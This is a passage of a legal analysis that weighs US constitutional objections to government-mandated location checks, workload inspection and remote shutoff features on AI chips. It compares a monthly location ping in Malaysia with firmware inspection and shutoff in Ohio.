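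National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* predicts that *Chatrie* will help businesses as well as individuals resist broad demands for digital records, although the case was about one man's phone. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch said he would replace the privacy test with one based on property, and he regarded the location data as an electronic diary that belonged to the user, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). His approach could help companies more directly, because a company's usage logs look even more like its own papers than location data looks like a user's diary.

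The government's best precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let the Treasury require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. BIS could make a similarly narrow demand by asking only for the number of chips, their total computing time and the countries of the largest customers. A broader demand would be riskier. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its hosts every month, finding that the law probably authorized unreasonable searches of the company's records.

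Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list monitoring of workloads (the jobs that chips run) as a possible tool for overseeing AI. They warn that it could expose personal data and trade secrets, and they recommend privacy-protecting technology and an exemption for small-scale computing. Monitoring might still count as a search with both safeguards in place, though they would make the search more reasonable.

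If a chip examined every job but reported only whether the job was permitted, the government could cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), which held that a drug dog's sniff of a car is not a search because it reveals only contraband. But training a large AI model is generally legal, so the comparison would work only if Congress had banned the kind of training the chip was built to detect.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

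A regulatory search usually needs no criminal warrant, but the business must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot.

Closely regulated industries have less protection. The Court in *Patel* counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Lower courts have since treated pharmacies, day care centers and even jewelers as closely regulated, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). The government can search such a business without a warrant or a prior hearing if it meets the three conditions of *New York v. Burger* (1987):

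- the regulation serves a substantial government interest
- the searches are necessary to make the regulation work
- the rules on when and how searches happen are certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant

The closest test so far of compulsory location tracking involved fishing boats. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a GPS device that records their boat's position once a minute, even on personal trips. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule. According to *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025), the court called the searches "minimally intrusive" and noted that officials had no discretion over whom to track.

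A monthly location check on a chip seems milder than the tracking of Maine's lobstermen, but the case is a weaker precedent than it looks because each side conceded an important point. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Maine accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. The court therefore decided neither question. Frank Thompson's lawyers, writing at inversecondemnation (2026), argued that the ruling conflicted with decisions of two other appeals courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (AP, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*), leaving the ruling in place without endorsing it.

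In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down a Commerce Department rule requiring charter boat owners to install trackers that reported at least hourly. Each tracker cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, or 13% to 15% of a typical owner's $26,000 annual income in the first year. Judge Elrod wrote that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but the court struck it down on other grounds. The law firm Liskow notes that the government had failed to show that charter fishing was closely regulated.

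The fishing statute expressly let Commerce require equipment to help enforce it. The rule still failed in court because captains already reported their trips and the government could not name one who had reported inaccurately. Recent smuggling cases give BIS much better evidence of deception. Export law also directly concerns a chip's location.

BIS could argue that exporting advanced chips is a closely regulated business, because exporters are subject to licensing, record-keeping requirements and end-use checks. That argument is much weaker for a domestic data center, which follows ordinary business rules, as the hotels in *Patel* did. BIS could still subpoena the data center's records if the company could challenge the demand before facing a penalty. Continuous inspection is harder to reconcile with *Patel*, because the government would have the data before the company could object to any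 particular search.

### Chips that foreigners own abroad

A Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia probably could not make any of these Fourth Amendment arguments. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad when he had no significant voluntary connection to the United States. In 2020 the Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights either. Foreign companies generally need property or a presence in the United States to claim due process.

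Microsoft keeps its Fourth Amendment rights when it runs a data center in Malaysia, but they are weaker there. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2008 that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but need no warrant. The company's American customers also have rights. A location check reveals nothing about them, but an inspection of workloads might collect their data along with everyone else's, so the Constitution would still limit some BIS searches of foreign data centers.

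### Whether required firmware is speech

In the 1990s, two academics challenged export controls that stopped them from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in 1999, holding that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

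Both men wanted to publish code for other people to read. Nvidia would instead object that the government was forcing it to write code. Apple made this argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to write software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple said the order compelled it to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objection.

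Courts would probably treat a location check mainly as a product function, because the firmware tells the chip to sign a message and isn't read for its ideas. When a law targets what code does, judges usually ask whether the law serves an important interest unrelated to speech and burdens no more speech than it needs to. An appeals court in New York used this test in 2001 to uphold a ban on sharing software that unlocked DVDs. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied a similar test to uphold the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, giving considerable weight to the government's national security judgment. A location check that applies to every customer regardless of what they compute should pass easily.

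The company could also object to the message the chip sends. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded abortions. The notices did not describe the centers' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject.

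A chip's location is a fact about the seller's own product, and the chip would report it to a regulator rather than the public. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a duty to report investment holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Four years later it struck down a requirement that companies state publicly that their products had not been found to be free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. BIS would therefore face less constitutional risk if it collected location data privately than if it made companies put a security label on their chips.

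A requirement to report whether a training run is "dangerous" would be harder to defend than a requirement to report a fact such as the number of operations, because whether a run is dangerous is partly an opinion. In 2024 the appeals court in San Francisco held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

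A digital license that stopped a chip after a fixed amount of computing would apply regardless of subject matter. If the chip instead stopped when someone trained a model on texts about chemistry, a customer could argue that the government was suppressing speech because of its content, which requires a much stronger justification. The government might have one if the model would help people make chemical weapons, but it would also have to show that a narrower rule would not work.

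### Whether a required feature takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a New York law that made landlords accept a cable company's wires and boxes on their buildings, and held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small. A chip owner could argue that mandated circuits permanently occupy its chip.

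But the Court noted that the case might have been different if the landlords had owned the equipment. It also said its decision did not affect ordinary requirements that landlords provide mailboxes and smoke detectors. A location-checking feature is like a smoke detector in this respect, because the chip's owner also owns the feature.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) helps companies somewhat more. California had let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Court held that this was a taking even though the visits were temporary. A cloud company could compare a government inspection program on its chips to those visits. However, the government can receive a signed message without entering the building, and the Court exempted reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires as a condition of a permit.

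A rule can be a taking even if it doesn't occupy or seize property, if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a court considers the rule's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The city had stopped a railroad from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, but the railroad lost because it could still run the station at a profit. A chip with a location check can do the same work as before, so its owner would almost certainly lose a takings claim too.

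A remote shutoff differs because it makes a chip useless until someone restarts it. If the government shut down 10,000 chips worth $25,000 each, it would idle $250 million of equipment. An owner that had bought the chips before the law allowed shutoffs would have a strong argument that the shutoff defeated its expectations. The government would reply that it had taken nothing for its own use. It would have a better reply if the owner had broken the law, since the Constitution generally does not require payment for property that an owner forfeits as a punishment.

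The Takings Clause also protects trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had submitted test data to the government in order to sell its products. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data would be a taking if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted it. The company had no takings claim for data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it.

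A cloud company might consider even the number of its chips in each country a trade secret, as Frank Thompson worried that the tracker would reveal his best fishing spots. Logs of how a laboratory trains its models would be far more valuable. Under ECRA, much of what exporters tell BIS is already confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. If officials gave a company's data to a competitor, the company could cite this promise of confidentiality, but the government could respond that the exception was already in the law.

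A court that finds a taking usually awards compensation rather than blocking the rule. Congress could therefore keep a requirement that takes property if it is willing to pay the owners.

### Shutting down a chip by mistake

Due process generally requires notice and a fair chance to respond before the government deprives someone of property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting as it did.

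Even a small error rate would matter for chips with expiring licenses. Suppose each of 100,000 chips needed a new license file every week, and one renewal in 10,000 wrongly failed:

100,000 chips × 52 renewals a year ÷ 10,000 = 520 mistaken shutdowns a year

One idle chip may cost its owner little, but stopping a few chips can halt a large training run. An owner would have a good argument that the system should warn it before stopping any chips and let a person review the case, because both safeguards would cost little compared with the losses they prevented.

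The government can act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, partly because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterward. BIS could rely on that precedent if it had evidence that smugglers were about to move a shipment of chips to China. Immediately shutting down chips in an Ohio data center over a missed reply would be much harder to justify.

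The government must provide due process even when it acts on national security grounds. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to respond. A chip owner facing a shutoff could reasonably demand at least the same.

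An owner might have no constitutional claim if the cause was a simple software bug. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official's carelessness does not deprive anyone of property in the constitutional sense. The owner would have to seek damages under ordinary negligence law, and the government has broad immunity from such suits. But if BIS knowingly ran a system that made frequent errors and offered no way to correct them, the owner could challenge the system itself.

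### Conditions on licenses, contracts and subsidies

Nobody has to export chips, so the government could argue that a company consents to a governance feature by accepting an export license. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits that argument, because the government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit if the condition has too little to do with the benefit. In cases about building permits, the Supreme Court requires the condition to be closely connected to the harm the construction might cause, and its burden to be roughly proportional to that harm.

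A location check on an exported chip would easily meet this standard, because the harm is that someone will move the chip, and the check is a way to detect that. The government can also cite the Court's position, since at least 1904, that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. BIS would have a harder time requiring Nvidia to open its American customers' workloads to inspection in return for permission to export to Malaysia.

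The consent argument largely fails for domestic sales. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant on the condition that people give up their rights. It distinguished Monsanto's pesticides, which were dangerous, from raisins, which it called "a healthy snack." An AI chip presumably falls somewhere between the two, so Congress would have to explain why an ordinary sale to an Ohio data center is dangerous enough to need a permit.

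The government has more freedom when it buys chips or pays for factories, as long as its terms concern what it is paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the program. A cloud company could cite that decision if a Pentagon contract required workload inspection in all its data centers. It would have trouble citing it against a location check, because the doctrine applies only when a company is asked to give up a right.

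Giving chip owners a genuine choice would reduce the constitutional problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting AI developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits. The plan covers developers, not chips, but Congress could offer chip owners a similar exchange. An owner that refused would be no worse off than before, so it would have a weak argument that the government had forced it to give up a right.

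### A location ping in Malaysia and a shutoff in Ohio

Suppose Congress had clearly authorized two rules, leaving companies with only constitutional objections. Under the Malaysian rule, 1,000 new chips respond to a landmark server once a month, and BIS learns only whether they are still in an approved country. Under the Ohio rule, firmware examines every job on 10,000 chips that an American cloud company already owns. The firmware sends summaries to BIS, which can stop any chip immediately.

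| Claim | Ping in Malaysia | Inspection and shutoff in Ohio | Why the claim grows stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search | Very weak | Strong | The operator and its customers have full Fourth Amendment rights, and the firmware examines their private work |
| Compelled or restricted speech | Very weak | Weak to strong, depending on what triggers a shutoff | BIS could stop a job because of its subject |
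| Taking of the chip | Very weak | Moderate, and stronger for a long shutdown | The chip stops working, and the owner bought it before the rule |
| Taking of trade secrets | Weak | Moderate to strong if the data leaks | Summaries could reveal how a laboratory trains its models |
| Denial of due process | Weak, since a missed reply stops nothing | Strong | BIS can idle valuable property before the owner can respond |
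| Unconstitutional condition | Weak | Strong if the government relies on consent | A domestic sale is not a benefit that the government grants |

The constitutional risk of a mandate depends partly on the chip owner's nationality, but inspection and shutoff requirements create most of it. Requiring chips in Malaysia to report their location would probably be lawful even if an American company owned them, because the reports would reveal little private information. If the chips were in Ohio, the government could no longer use an export license to justify the requirement, but the company would still struggle to show that the country where a chip is located is private.

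The search and due process claims threaten the Ohio rule most because they could lead a court to block it, while the takings claims would mostly make it more expensive. Customers might be better plaintiffs than the cloud company, because a hospital or a newspaper has its own privacy and speech rights.

Congress could fix much of this in the statute. It could limit routine reports to total computing time and require a court order before officials looked at the content of a job. *Chatrie* left room for warrantless searches in emergencies, so the statute could include an emergency exception. Congress could also require BIS to give notice before a shutdown, or a hearing within days if there was no time for notice. An Ohio rule with those limits would have a reasonable chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, but BIS could no longer watch every job as it ran.
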